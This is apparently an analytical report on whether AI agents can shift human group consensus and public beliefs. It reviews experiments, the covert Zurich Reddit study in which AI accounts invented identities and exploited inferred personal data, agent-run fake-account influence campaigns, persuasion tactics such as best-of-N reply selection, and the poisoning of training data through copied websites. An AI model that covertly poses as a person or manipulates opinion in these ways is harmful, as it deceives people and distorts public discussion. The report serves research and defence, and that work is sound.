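### Twenty-four players describe a shape

In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had groups of 24 players meet in random pairs for 40 rounds. In each round, both partners saw the same tangram, an abstract figure made of seven flat pieces, and each wrote one English sentence describing it. They then saw each other's sentence and a score for how similar the two sentences were, which determined their pay. The human participants, recruited at Chinese universities, knew that some partners might be AI, but not how many. The researchers ran the agents on Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a language model that can also process images, and instructed them to earn as many points as possible.

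The researchers measured consensus as the average similarity between the final descriptions of each pair of group members, including agents. A score of 1 means that a program that compares sentences rated all the descriptions as having the same meaning.

| Agents in the group | People | Consensus strength | Change from people only | Pairs of two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0.695 | – | 100% |
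| 3 (12.5%) | 21 | 0.751 | +8.0% | 76% |
| 8 (33.3%) | 16 | 0.534 | −23.1% | 43% |
| 12 (50%) | 12 | 0.594 | −14.5% | 24% |
| 18 (75%) | 6 | 0.725 | +4.3% | 5% |

Chen and colleagues explain this rise, fall and recovery by who adapted to whom. When there were three agents, they mostly adopted the people's way of describing the figure and helped it spread. With 8 or 12 agents, people moved toward the agents' descriptions more than the agents moved toward theirs, but neither side fully adopted the other's. With 18 agents, the group settled on the agents' way of describing the figure.

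The groups also settled on different kinds of description. The group with three agents compared the figure to something familiar, using words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while the group with 18 listed the figure's parts, using words such as "triangle" and "asymmetrical". Their final descriptions averaged 0.80 and 0.05, respectively, on a scale from 0 to 1 for how much a description draws on real-world comparisons. Chen and colleagues argue that lists of parts are harder for newcomers to pick up and less efficient in longer conversations, although the experiment didn't test either claim.

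The agents had no instructions to coordinate or to persuade anyone. Before any interaction, their descriptions were much more alike than people's, because they all came from one language model. These descriptions also changed less during the game, and in the first 20 rounds people adopted more from their partners than agents did. Ordinary copies of one model can thus behave somewhat like a committed minority even when nobody has organized them.

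In Chen and colleagues' paper, each agent used the words that lasted to the end roughly one and a half times as often as each person did when those words were new. This ratio comes from a score of 60.7%, which they had adjusted for the number of agents, so 50% would mean that an agent and a person contributed equally. Chen and colleagues write that a third of the members contributed 60.7% of the lasting words, which makes the agents look more dominant than they were.

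### One group for each condition

The first five conditions had 24, 21, 16, 12 and 6 human participants, so each condition had one group of 24, counting the agents. Three more conditions, each with 16 people and eight agents, account for the rest of the 127 human participants. Chen and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for the drops at 33.3% and 50%, but these can only reflect variation among the members of each group, not how much the result would differ with another group under the same conditions. The members of a group also influence each other for 40 rounds, so their final descriptions are not independent.

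Even if the share of agents had no effect, the two lowest of the five consensus scores would fall at 33.3% and 50% one time in ten by chance. The dip at 33.3% has some further support, because two of the three additional groups, which used the same model with different instructions, scored about as low or lower. The gain from three agents and the recovery with 18 were each observed in only one group.

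The recovered score of 0.725 in the group with 18 agents mostly reflects agreement among the agents, because 55% of all pairs consist of two agents and only 5% of two people. But the six people also moved toward the agents' starting descriptions, which is separate evidence that they adapted. Chen and colleagues suggest using few agents where people should shape their own norms and more where a group needs to avoid agreeing too early, as in brainstorming. That advice is premature because each condition had only one group.

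### More persistent, more accommodating and weaker agents

To find out why the agents had this influence, Chen and colleagues kept the number of agents at eight but changed their behavior. They told one set to keep their wording as consistent as possible and to avoid adopting a partner's expressions that didn't match their own view of the image. They told another set to observe their partners closely and imitate their phrasing. They also scored how much the agents contributed to the ideas behind the final descriptions, using the same method as for the words, and divided the idea score by the word score.

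| Eight agents in a group of 24 | Consensus strength | Influence on ideas relative to words |
|---|---|---|
| No extra instructions | 0.534 | 0.60 |
| Told to persist | about 0.48 | 1.30 |
| Told to adopt | no significant change | 0.34 |
| Weaker model | 0.725 | 0.46 |

Agents that persisted influenced the group's ideas more, but the group agreed less. In the models, opposed camps stall agreement in a similar way, although here one camp was ordinary people who had become used to each other's descriptions. Committed minorities of about this size did win over the groups that Centola and colleagues studied, but participants there were rewarded only for exact matches. In the tangram game, the agents' sentences were similar but not identical, and people still earned something for a partial match, so they had less reason to give up their own descriptions.

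With the weaker model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, consensus was slightly higher than in the group without agents. Chen and colleagues explain that the model couldn't describe the figure consistently from round to round, so it didn't pull people away from each other. But more than half of the pairs in that group included an agent, so average consensus would hardly have been that high unless the agents ended up fairly close to the people, perhaps by simply following them. Either way, a model's capability can matter as much as the number of copies in a group, so an experiment with one model doesn't show what share of agents would be safe with another.

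### Partners taken for AI

After the game, each participant reviewed nine of their rounds, guessed whether the partner had been a person or an AI, and rated from 1 to 5 how willing they would be to adopt the partner's description. Willingness was 0.46 points lower (95% interval 0.25 to 0.67) when they thought the partner was an AI, after adjusting for the description's length and its similarity to their own and the group's descriptions. The interval is probably too narrow, because the analysis treats 495 ratings by 55 people as independent.

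The direction of cause is also uncertain, since people may guess that an AI wrote a description because they find it odd or unhelpful. People were also more willing to adopt a description if it was close to what the rest of the group was writing, and two standard deviations of extra closeness offset the whole penalty. In the group with 18 agents, people instead favored partners they took for AI by 0.88 points, but this result comes from six people. They also agreed less with the final description than people in the group with three agents did. They seem to have adopted the agents' wording without being persuaded by it.

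A penalty on suspected AI protects a group only if people suspect the right partners. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* reports an experiment in which 786 people worked in groups of three that could include undisclosed AI agents. Participants labeled 32% of their AI teammates as AI, but also 28% of their human ones. If the 0.46-point penalty applied there, an AI agent would lose 0.15 points on average and a person 0.13, so people would penalize each other almost as much as they penalized the AI agents. Agents in the tangram game may have been easier to spot because they repeatedly listed triangles.

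Whether an agent was supportive or contrarian affected participants' trust more than whether a teammate was AI or human. Participants rated AI teammates 0.25 points lower on trust than human ones, and agents instructed to be contrarian 0.7 points lower than supportive ones. An operator whose agents need to disagree with the group may therefore lose more trust from the disagreement than from using AI.

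In some tasks, people didn't resist AI partners. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) reports no evidence that an AI label reduced cooperation in mixed groups with a human majority. Participants saw only the group's overall behavior, so they couldn't respond to any one member. In two studies, of 1,786 and 2,611 people, *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) had groups of four or five discuss AI in healthcare for ten minutes while a bot raised arguments that nobody had mentioned. The participants then expressed a wider range of arguments, even when the bot's name identified it as an AI. People may resist a new argument less than a request to give up their own wording.

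### Twenty-five positions and a question about red meat

Gaubert and colleagues studied a factual question, whether red meat causes cancer and cardiovascular disease. They used a five-by-five grid, as *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025) had done for storytelling with 879 people. Each position in the grid began with a statement for or against the claim, with a slight majority on one side. In each of eight rounds, a new participant took over each position, read its previous statement and the neighboring ones, picked one and rewrote it. The network without AI used 200 people. In the hybrid network, 100 people filled half of the positions and Grok agents filled the other half. The people weren't told which statements came from AI.

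The variance of the statements, coded as −1, 0 or 1, fell from near 1 to 0.45 in the human network and 0.20 in the hybrid one. Gaubert and colleagues suggest that the agents may have helped by writing statements that combined both views, but they stress that these results are preliminary.

The researchers ran each of these two networks only once. They ran the version with only Grok agents 21 times, and the confidence interval they report implies that the final variance had a standard deviation of about 0.3 across runs. If human and hybrid networks vary as much, a gap of 0.25 between two single runs could easily arise by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of that size, the researchers would need about 23 networks of each kind, with about 6,900 people in total.

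In the hybrid network, statements against the claim disappeared, leaving only neutral statements and statements in favor, so the lower variance doesn't mean that the two sides met in the middle. With only those two values, a variance of 0.20 corresponds to a split of about 7 to 18 between them.

The experiment can't show a change in belief, mainly because participants were told to pick the statement the group would most likely agree with and rewrite it to reflect the group's views. Someone convinced that red meat is harmless could correctly report that the group thought otherwise. Each person also took part only once, so the experiment couldn't track anyone's opinion from one round to the next. It followed 25 statements through a chain of people, which is useful for studying how a claim changes as it spreads.

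### Accurate bots and political claims

In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment run around the 2024 US presidential election, with 1,265 participants in sessions of 10 to 28. Participants rated how far they believed political statements on a five-point scale and gave reasons. They then saw three other responses to each statement and rated it again. In the control condition, all three came from other participants, while in the treatment condition one came from a bot that always gave the right answer. The bot ran on GPT-4o-mini, drew on a collection of more than 70,000 news articles, and adapted its sources and style of argument to the participant.

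Participants moved an average of 0.35 points toward the truth with the bot and 0.10 without it. The paper's table swaps the two labels, but the text and a further analysis show which is which. With the bot, participants moved an average of 0.47 points in rounds when they chose to follow it and 0.21 when they didn't, so the overall average with the bot can't be 0.10.

The difference of 0.25 points is about half a standard deviation, which is substantial for one short message. It held for true and false statements, before and after the election. But even with the bot, participants said they hadn't changed their minds in about half of the cases. The experiment also doesn't show how much the personalization or the AI mattered, because Proma and colleagues didn't include a bot with a standard message, or a person who always gave the right answer with sources. Such a person might have done just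 as well.

Participants then chose three of six sources to follow in the next round. About 70% followed the bot at least once, and more than half of those followed it in all three rounds. In any given round, participants followed the bot about as often as people in the control condition followed their most accurate peer. The bot may therefore have been popular because it was accurate, rather than because people were drawn to AI. Participants knew from the start that a bot might be present, and 51% of those exposed to one said afterwards that they had encountered a bot, compared with 22% in the control condition.

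Proma and colleagues conclude that the bot also changed which people participants followed. They scored the followed sources by their distance from the truth, from 0 to 4, and left out the most accurate one so that the bot wouldn't count. The average was 1.55 with the bot and 2.02 without it. This scoring favors the bot condition. Suppose Ana follows three people at distances of 1, 2 and 3. Without the most accurate one, the average is 2.5. If she replaces one of the three at random with the bot, the bot is left out instead, and the expected average of the other two is 2. Her expected score improves by half a point even though she has no new preference for accurate people. Since many participants followed the bot, this could explain much of the gap. The evidence that people will follow a useful bot is therefore stronger than the evidence that the bot steers them toward like-minded humans.

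### Beliefs, wording and choices

Only one of the main experiments measured what people themselves thought was true.

| Experiment | What people gave | What it expressed | Groups per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shirado and Christakis (2017) | A color | A move in a game | 20 to 30 |
| Chen and colleagues | A description | Wording likely to match a partner's | 1 |
| Gaubert and colleagues | A statement on red meat | What the group would accept | 1 with people only, 1 hybrid |
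| Proma and colleagues | A rating of a claim | Their own belief | Many sessions of 10 to 28 people |

Other studies of hybrid groups measure performance. Li, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search*, found that groups of people and AI agents did better at a word-guessing task than groups of either alone, but guessing better doesn't require anyone to change an opinion. The zealot voting game recorded votes rather than opinions. The experiment in which AI agents argued with people did record opinions, but each group had three agents and only one person. So there is much more evidence that agents affect choices and wording than that they affect beliefs in a network of people.

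The result on beliefs also comes from a bot that was always right and could cite news reports. An agent that repeats a falsehood would have to find or invent evidence, and two accurate peers might help people resist it. Proma and colleagues think a malicious bot could plausibly spread misinformation in the same way, but they didn't test one.

The experiment also doesn't show what happens when an agent keeps repeating one claim, because every round brought a new statement. Suppose people start two points from the truth, so that the bot's additional effect of 0.25 points moves them an eighth of the way. If the bot kept repeating its message, people without anchors in the averaging models would eventually move all the way to its position, but people with anchors of 0.3 would move only 29% of the way. Researchers could test which outcome occurs by keeping the agent on a single claim for many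 rounds and asking people privately what they believe, both during the exchange and some weeks after the agent leaves.

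## Whether a few AI agents can shift beliefs on real platforms

In an experiment, researchers can make sure that people see what an AI agent writes. On a real platform, an agent has to find its own audience and compete with everyone else for attention. The claim that a few covert agents can change what a population believes therefore depends on five premises:

1. Agents can join unrecognized.
2. Enough people see what they post.
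3. People who see it change their minds.
4. The change lasts and spreads to others.
5. Rival influences don't cancel it.

For a rough estimate of the effect, multiply four factors:

shift in the average opinion = share of people reached × average change among them × share of the change that lasts × share that rivals leave intact

If any factor is close to zero, the result is too. There is good evidence that agents can pass for people and that talking to an AI changes opinions, but much less evidence on how many people covert agents reach or what happens afterwards.

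### A covert experiment on Reddit

Change My View is a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters can award a "delta" to a comment that changes or seriously challenges their view. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on the forum without telling its users. Their extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), cites experts who warn that malicious actors could use AI to manipulate public opinion.

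*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) reports that language models wrote 16 candidate replies to each post, another model chose the best, and an account posted it after a random delay. Some replies were generic. Others used the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which a language model had inferred from the person's earlier posts. The rest came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas.

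According to The Decoder, the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas. Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* reports that, according to the researchers' draft, the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, and Dataconomy gives a success rate of 18% for the personalized replies. These claimed rates must leave out some of the comments. If 18% is six times the human rate, the human rate is 3%, and the least successful type of AI reply must have succeeded about 9% of the time. But 9% of 1,783 comments would be 160 deltas, more than the 137 received. Across all the comments, the success rate was 7.7%, about two and a half times the implied human rate.

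Even that comparison probably overstates how persuasive the AI was. People on a forum often reply quickly, whereas each AI account posted the best of 16 attempts, with a median length of 226 words. A delta is also a public award from someone who asked for counterarguments, so it doesn't show what that person believed a month later, or how someone who hadn't asked would react.

The experiment is more informative about whether agents can pass for people. According to the draft, users never raised concerns that the comments might come from AI. Some may have suspected it without saying so, but the moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers contacted them in March 2025, after it had ended.

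Jaidka and Ahmed analyzed the 1,532 comments that the moderators later released. In 43% of them, the account claimed an identity or experience of its own, such as being a trauma counselor or an immigrant. In 46%, the comment referred to an identity of the poster or another group, and 67% did at least one of the two. The coding was broad enough that one comment counted because it mentioned teenagers, so the 67% is not the share of comments that exploited personal data. The 43% is a better measure of how often the accounts pretended to be someone. The released data don't show which type of reply each comment was, so nobody can use them to check whether the invented identities or the personal data made the comments more persuasive.

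Compared with human counterarguments on the forum, the AI comments disagreed more, claimed authority more often, and relied more on outside sources than on personal experience. These differences may be impossible to notice in a single comment, even if they are visible across 1,532 comments.

The experiment also tested how accounts argue with individuals, which is narrower than coordinated influence. The 1,532 comments were spread over 1,515 threads, so nearly every thread contained only one of them, and the accounts never tried to create an apparent majority.

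Nobody on the forum had agreed to take part or to have an AI infer their ethnicity and politics. Users found out on April 26, 2025, when the moderators published what had happened. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and Reddit banned the accounts. The lead researcher received a formal warning.

### What platforms can detect

Comparing thousands of accounts may expose fake ones that fool readers. In 2023, the Observatory on Social Media's *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* described a network of over a thousand fake Twitter accounts that used ChatGPT to write posts and reply to each other. Programs designed to recognize AI-written text couldn't tell these accounts from human ones, but the accounts' patterns of coordination revealed that they were fake.

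Three years later, Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) found generative AI in every covert influence network it described. One Russian network invented a think tank and gave its fictitious analysts AI-generated photos, biographies and videos of them speaking to the camera. Meta says it identified such networks through their behavior, technical traces and links between accounts, and concludes that these methods still work. The networks Meta found can't support that conclusion on their own, because nobody outside the operations knows how many it missed.

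Operators also have a large supply of accounts. Meta describes about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts mass-produced in Pakistan, which it believes somebody was storing until they were old enough to look genuine. An operator who can easily replace deleted accounts may not need any one of them to last, but has to build an audience again for each replacement.

### How many people see the posts

The clearest evidence on reach predates today's AI agents. Eady and colleagues (2023) studied the Twitter campaign that Russia's Internet Research Agency ran during the 2016 US election. According to Schroeder and colleagues' summary, 1% of users saw 70% of the campaign's content, and the researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

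Suppose a campaign like this gets 100,000 views among 10,000 users, and the 100 most exposed users see 700 posts each while the other 9,900 see about three each. If those 100 people already agree with the campaign, most of the views are wasted. The average of ten views per user would not show how unevenly the views were spread.

The result doesn't rule out a small effect from the campaign. Schroeder and colleagues also point out that the agency wanted to spread distrust and uncertainty as well as change votes. They expect AI to remove the limits of cost and speed that human operators faced. But people would still have limited time to read posts, so AI would increase reach only if it also helped accounts find the right communities and win followers there, which Schroeder and colleagues think it can.

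Meta's figures suggest that the number of accounts in a network is a poor guide to the size of its audience. The table shows five of the networks Meta removed, counting only their Instagram accounts.

| Network | Accounts removed | Followers | Followers per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, aimed at the US | 31 | 79,400 | 2,560 |
| Iran, aimed mainly at Azerbaijan | 96 | 77,200 | 800 |
| Israel, aimed at several countries | 1,044 | 248,000 | 240 |
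| Ukraine and Bulgaria, aimed at the US and Europe | 16 | 500 | 30 |
| Russia, aimed mainly at France | 8 | 200 | 25 |

The Russian network had convincing personas, including the fake think tank, but they did not bring it an audience. The Israeli network used clusters of automated accounts to comment on its main accounts and make them look popular, so most of its accounts may not have been meant to attract followers. Follower counts may also exaggerate reach, since followers can be fake or scroll past a post without reading it.

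A small audience can still matter if it includes people others listen to. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) examines this for Africa, where an estimated 36% of people used the internet in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide. Those online include many journalists, officials, teachers and religious leaders, whose posts spread through radio programs and offline conversations. People who hear a false claim on the radio may have fewer clues to its origin, because they can't look at the account that posted it.

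Some campaigns aim mainly for attention. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, December 2026) introduced a study by Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub of a Russian campaign called Storm-1516. The researchers followed fabricated stories about Ukraine's president from social media into Google searches. Searches are good evidence that a story reached people and made them curious, but people may search for a rumor to check whether it is false.

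### What a conversation with an AI changes

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trials of AI persuasion. In three experiments with 76,977 people in the UK, participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after discussing the issue with one of 19 language models. The researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

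A conversation with GPT-4o moved people about 10 points toward the AI's side, compared with about 7 for a 200-word message by the same model. The conversation was 41% more persuasive, and with GPT-4.5 the advantage was 52%. The points are average changes on a scale of agreement, not the percentage of people who changed sides.

The AI persuaded people best when the researchers told it to supply facts and evidence, which raised the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Tailoring arguments to the individual added only about 0.4 points, so the profiling on Reddit may have mattered less than it seemed to. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of methods would move people by 15.9 points, with about 30% of the AI's claims inaccurate. But telling a model to make up information did not make it more persuasive. An operator may therefore gain more from making many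 relevant claims than from lying, although a model that makes many claims also tends to get more of them wrong.

Operators don't need the most advanced models either. Hackenburg and colleagues had a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, write at least 12 versions of each reply, and trained another model to choose the most persuasive one. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, about the same as an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The accounts on Reddit also chose the best of several replies.

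Human opponents may not be able to match AI agents' persuasiveness. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI was more persuasive than even the experts.

Researchers agree less on how much the conversation itself adds. Argyle and colleagues (2025) also found that AI-written arguments changed attitudes, but they found no evidence that interaction or personal targeting worked much better than a single generic message. The difference in Hackenburg and colleagues' trials was about three points, which takes many participants to detect reliably.

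Both kinds of experiment hold people's attention much better than a feed does. Participants in the conversations stayed for nine minutes and seven turns on average, although they could have stopped after two turns and still been paid. Those who read the 200-word message had also agreed to take a survey. On a platform, Ana might give the same message two seconds between a video and a photo of Ben's dog. If she doesn't reply, the agent can't respond to her objections. Hackenburg and colleagues consider this the most important limit on their results, because they don't know how many people would choose to have long political discussions with an AI outside a survey.

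The same limit doesn't apply to chatbots. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* notes that hundreds of millions of people talk to them each week, sometimes about politics. The trials therefore more directly support concern about an assistant that many people already consult than about covert accounts that comment on strangers' posts.

### Whether the change lasts and spreads

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again a month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of the GPT-4o conversations remained. An initial change of 10 points would have shrunk to about 4.

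This fits neither extreme of the models. If people's anchors were fixed and they kept discussing the issue, they would eventually return fully to their original opinion. The remaining 4 points may mean that few people had discussed the issue since, or that the conversation had changed the opinion they fall back on. A single follow-up isn't enough to separate these explanations or to predict the next months. If 60% of the remaining effect disappeared each month, 6% of the original effect would be left after three months, but the decline might also level off.

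A persistent agent could talk with Ana every month. If each conversation added 10 points and 40% of the effect survived until the next, the effect would level off at about 17 points just after a conversation and 7 just before the next. That assumes later conversations work as well as the first, which seems unlikely once she has heard the arguments.

The trials measured only the people who talked to the AI, not their friends, so they contain no evidence about spread. The models can be used to estimate spread if influence passes on by averaging. Suppose 10% of a large group has a conversation with the AI that raises their anchors by 4 points, everyone hears everyone equally, and everyone's anchoring is 0.3. After the group has talked it over, those who spoke to the AI end up 1.5 points higher than they would have been, and everyone else ends up 0.3 points higher. The group's average rises by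 0.4 points, the same as if its members had not talked to each other.

Spreading therefore distributes the change in belief among more people without increasing the total. The total grows only if the people who talked to the AI are more influential than average, or if the group has a tipping point, as groups do when they choose a convention. Anyone who expects a small initial effect to snowball needs evidence of one of these conditions.

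### When others push back

In Hackenburg and colleagues' trials, nobody argued the other side, as somebody usually does in politics. If a group starts at 0.5 with anchoring of 0.3, one agent at 1 with an influence weight of 0.05 moves it to 0.552. Adding a rival agent at 0 with a weight of 0.04 brings the group back to 0.510, so the weaker rival cancels about four fifths of the effect.

Meta's report describes two real campaigns on opposing sides that both targeted audiences in Ukraine and Moldova, among other places. A Russian network criticized the two countries' governments, while a network linked to a Ukrainian living in Bulgaria tried to discredit politicians it considered pro-Russian. Even if such campaigns cancel each other out on average, they can still divide communities that hear different sides.

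Schroeder and colleagues doubt that well-meaning agents could simply offset malicious ones, because feeds often reward outrage and fear, and honest campaigners can't use false identities. This argument is reasonable about reach but less convincing about persuasion, because facts and evidence worked better than any other strategy in the conversation trials, and honest campaigners can use those too.

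We can now fill in the estimate from the start of the section with illustrative numbers. Suppose agents have a nine-minute conversation with 10% of a population, each conversation moves the person by 10 points on a 100-point scale, and 40% of that shift lasts for a month. Without rivals, the average opinion shifts by 0.4 points. If rivals cancel half of the effect, it shifts by 0.2. In a population of a million, this would take 100,000 conversations and 15,000 hours of people's attention. A thousand accounts could easily manage 100 conversations each, but it would be harder to find 100,000 people willing to talk to them.

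### The agent-run campaigns reported in 2026

The closest real cases of a swarm so far are the campaigns the New York Times reported in September 2026, in which AI agents ran thousands of fake accounts. According to The Jerusalem Post, US intelligence agencies and security experts traced the campaigns to state-backed groups in China and Iran and to two private Israeli firms. US officials said these were among the first campaigns in which agents built on Chinese open models handled every stage.

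One of the firms, IntelEye, used the Chinese model DeepSeek to run about 1,000 accounts that posted about the coming Israeli elections. Some supported Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and others opposed him. IntelEye denied running influence campaigns and said it was doing defensive research on how people could misuse such models. Its co-founder, Maor Sellek, said the company had bought 10,000 accounts and handed them to agents, but that only about 1,000 worked. The agents commented on posts to increase engagement but, according to Sellek, were not very successful.

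A company that denies trying to influence anyone has a reason to play down its success, so this is weak evidence that the agents failed. The number of working accounts is more informative. If nine in ten purchased accounts are useless, an operator has to buy ten times as many accounts as it wants active agents. Because the accounts argued on both sides, they might not have moved average opinion even if they increased engagement.

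Meta's August report also describes a commercial operation in Israel that connected an AI system to fake accounts and had it write comments suited to each post. Meta removed 1,044 Instagram accounts and 215 Facebook accounts. The number resembles IntelEye's, but the two may be unrelated, because Meta doesn't name the company behind the network and the targets it lists include France, the United Kingdom and Togo but not Israel.

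In October 2026, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues wrote that there was no clear evidence of fully autonomous AI swarms running influence operations at scale. Whether this contradicts the September reports depends on what counts as a swarm. They distinguish swarms from AI-assisted writing and from networks of fake personas that people manage centrally. They require a swarm to have several properties, and the reported campaigns clearly had only some of them.

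| Property of a swarm | The 2026 campaigns |
|---|---|
| Many agents | Yes, hundreds of agents with thousands of accounts |
| Coordination | Yes, according to US officials |
| Lasting roles or identities | Fake profiles, but unclear how long the agents maintained them |
| Adaptation to feedback | Comments suited to each post, but unclear whether agents learned from the response |
| Agents divide tasks among themselves | Unclear |

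People also made important decisions at IntelEye, where they bought the accounts and chose the model. Meta had not yet seen attackers use agents extensively. The evidence therefore supports the claim that agents have run fake accounts with little human help, but nobody has clearly shown a large swarm that plans and adapts by itself. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues expect mixed operations to come first, in which people supply local knowledge and judgment and AI supplies volume, translation and consistent personas.

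### The warning about swarms and the doubts about their effect

Schroeder and colleagues warn in *Science* about what such systems could do as they improve. Agents could map a social network to find receptive communities, and their varied posts could escape detectors that look for identical behavior. They could also test many versions of a message and keep those that work. The researchers mainly fear that agents could create a false consensus across many separate groups by exploiting people's tendency to count copies as independent voices.

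Schroeder and colleagues say these harms depend on how platforms rank posts, earn money and moderate. They also mention trends that could counteract the harms, such as people moving to smaller communities or relying more on news outlets they can hold accountable.

Agents could cause some harms without persuading anyone. They could harass a journalist until she stops publishing. People who suspect that any stranger might be a bot may withdraw from public discussion or accuse real people of being fake. Agents could also influence people through other AI systems. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that AI companies will collect them as training data. If this works, false claims could reach people through chatbots' answers without fake accounts needing any followers. The five premises concern only the claim about beliefs,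 so weak evidence for that claim is no reason to dismiss these other risks.

DiResta accepts that AI can increase both the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but considers the effect on public opinion an open question. DiResta's examples include Iranian state propagandists who used Anthropic's model Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns, and a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, who used it to produce articles. Both cases show operators working more efficiently. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues cite a similar result from a state-backed campaign that published more articles after it adopted AI, with no detected loss of credibility. However, readers can find an article credible without changing their opinion.

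The two positions are compatible, because DiResta's doubts are about measured effects, while Schroeder and colleagues warn about abilities that earlier campaigns lacked. Neither the 2016 result nor the trials can settle the matter. People ran the 2016 campaign and couldn't hold thousands of conversations at once, and the trials supplied their own audience. The missing evidence is a measurement of beliefs in a whole population with and without the agents.

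### How to measure an effect on a population

Such a study would have to randomize communities instead of individuals. If researchers showed agents' posts to Ana but not to Ben, and Ana then told Ben about them, comparing the two would understate the effect. Researchers could recruit several hundred online communities whose members agree to a study in which AI accounts may take part, and assign each community at random to one of four conditions:

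- no added accounts
- AI agents that argue for one position
- the same number of people who argue for that position
- AI agents that argue for both sides

Comparing the first two conditions would measure the agents' total effect. The third would show whether it matters that the agents are AI, and the fourth would show how much rivals cancel each other out. Researchers could also vary the number of agents to look for a threshold. To limit harm, the agents could argue only for accurate claims, or only about minor questions such as how a forum should organize its posts.

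The researchers would privately ask a random sample of members what they believe before the agents arrive, while the agents are active, and a month or more after the agents leave. The sample has to include people who never saw an agent's post, because any change in their beliefs would be evidence that the agents' influence had spread through other members. Records of who saw which posts would show how much of the result depends on the agents' reach. The main comparison should still cover everyone in each community, since people who read many of the agents' posts probably differed from the others to begin with.

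Detecting small effects would require a very large study. Suppose opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, differences between communities account for 2% of the variance, and researchers survey 100 people in each community. To have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point shift, they would need about 290 communities per condition, or about 105 if they adjust for people's earlier answers and these have a correlation of 0.8 with the later ones. Even with that adjustment, detecting the 0.4-point shift from the earlier example would take about 660 communities, or 66,000 people, per condition. A much smaller study that finds no effect can rule out a dramatic change in opinion but not a shift of 0.4 points.

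Asking for consent tells people that AI accounts may be present, which could make them more suspicious than usual, so the study might underestimate what covert agents can do. Platforms could avoid this problem by studying real campaigns that they discover. Jackson and Hendrix mention that X took down a network of 200,000 accounts. A platform that finds such a network could hide its posts in randomly chosen communities first and in the rest a few weeks later, and survey both groups in between.

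This would not expose anyone to new manipulation, although some communities would wait longer for protection. It would also measure a covert campaign with its actual audience and rivals. But, as with any removal of suspected accounts, it would measure only the influence the accounts were still adding when the platform found them, and would miss changes that persist without them.

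## Safeguards and what each one changes

Platforms and lawmakers are choosing safeguards before anyone has measured how much covert agents change a population's beliefs. The models can help them choose because each safeguard changes a particular quantity. In the uniform group, the agents' combined weight w is the number of agents a person hears times the weight each one gets, and platforms can try to lower either. Other safeguards discard extreme opinions, reveal which accounts belong together, preserve people's first judgments, label AI agents, or check AI intermediaries for bias.

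### Fewer accounts for each operator

A personhood credential lets people prove to a website that they are real without revealing who they are. If each person can get only one, an operator needs roughly one person for every account. In the design that *Clear Human Web* (2026) analyzes, the proof is based on identity data in a digital wallet. The holder uses the wallet to collect anonymous tokens and shows one to each site as proof.

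Suppose everyone in a group divides their attention equally among ten ordinary members and five agents, so that w, the agents' share of attention, is one third. With anchoring of 0.3, the agents move the group 44% of the way to the agents' position. If the operator can keep only one account, w falls to 1/11 and the group moves 18% of the way.

A smaller cut in the number of accounts can be enough to protect a convention. In a forum of 100 people, an operator would need to add about 32 accounts to reach the 24% critical mass in the model that Centola and colleagues fitted to their games. A limit that leaves the operator with 25 accounts could therefore prevent the group from switching to a new convention. An information cascade is harder to prevent by limiting accounts, because two early accounts can start one.

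The main drawback is that some people can't get a credential. *Clear Human Web* notes that its design excludes residents of countries outside the system and anyone without a personal device that can run the wallet. The state can also revoke someone's identity data, which stops that person from collecting new tokens. The system is also less anonymous when someone collects tokens at the moment they visit a site, because the issuer and the site can compare records and narrow down who it was.

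Schroeder and colleagues warn that millions of people online have no identification, that biometric checks put privacy at risk, and that real-name rules can endanger dissidents and whistleblowers. They suggest letting verified people post anonymously, repeating the checks periodically to catch hijacked accounts, and charging symbolic fees that would add up for anyone running thousands of bots.

A credential proves only that a person obtained it. That person can then let an AI agent write the posts, or sell the account. *Clear Human Web* cites research on a marketplace where AI agents hire people for tasks that include credential fraud, at a median price of $25. If a borrowed identity cost that much, 1,000 of them would cost $25,000. That might deter a prankster, but a government could afford it.

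### Less weight for each account

A platform can reduce an account's influence without removing it by showing its posts less prominently. At λ = 0.3, cutting w from 0.05 to 0.01 reduces the shift in the uniform group from about 0.10 to 0.02. Without anchors, the same cut only delays the outcome.

Limiting the weight of each account does little if the operator can add more accounts, since five accounts with a weight of 0.01 each have the same influence as one with a weight of 0.05. The platform also has to limit how many accounts an operator can add, or cap the combined weight of accounts it believes belong to the same operator.

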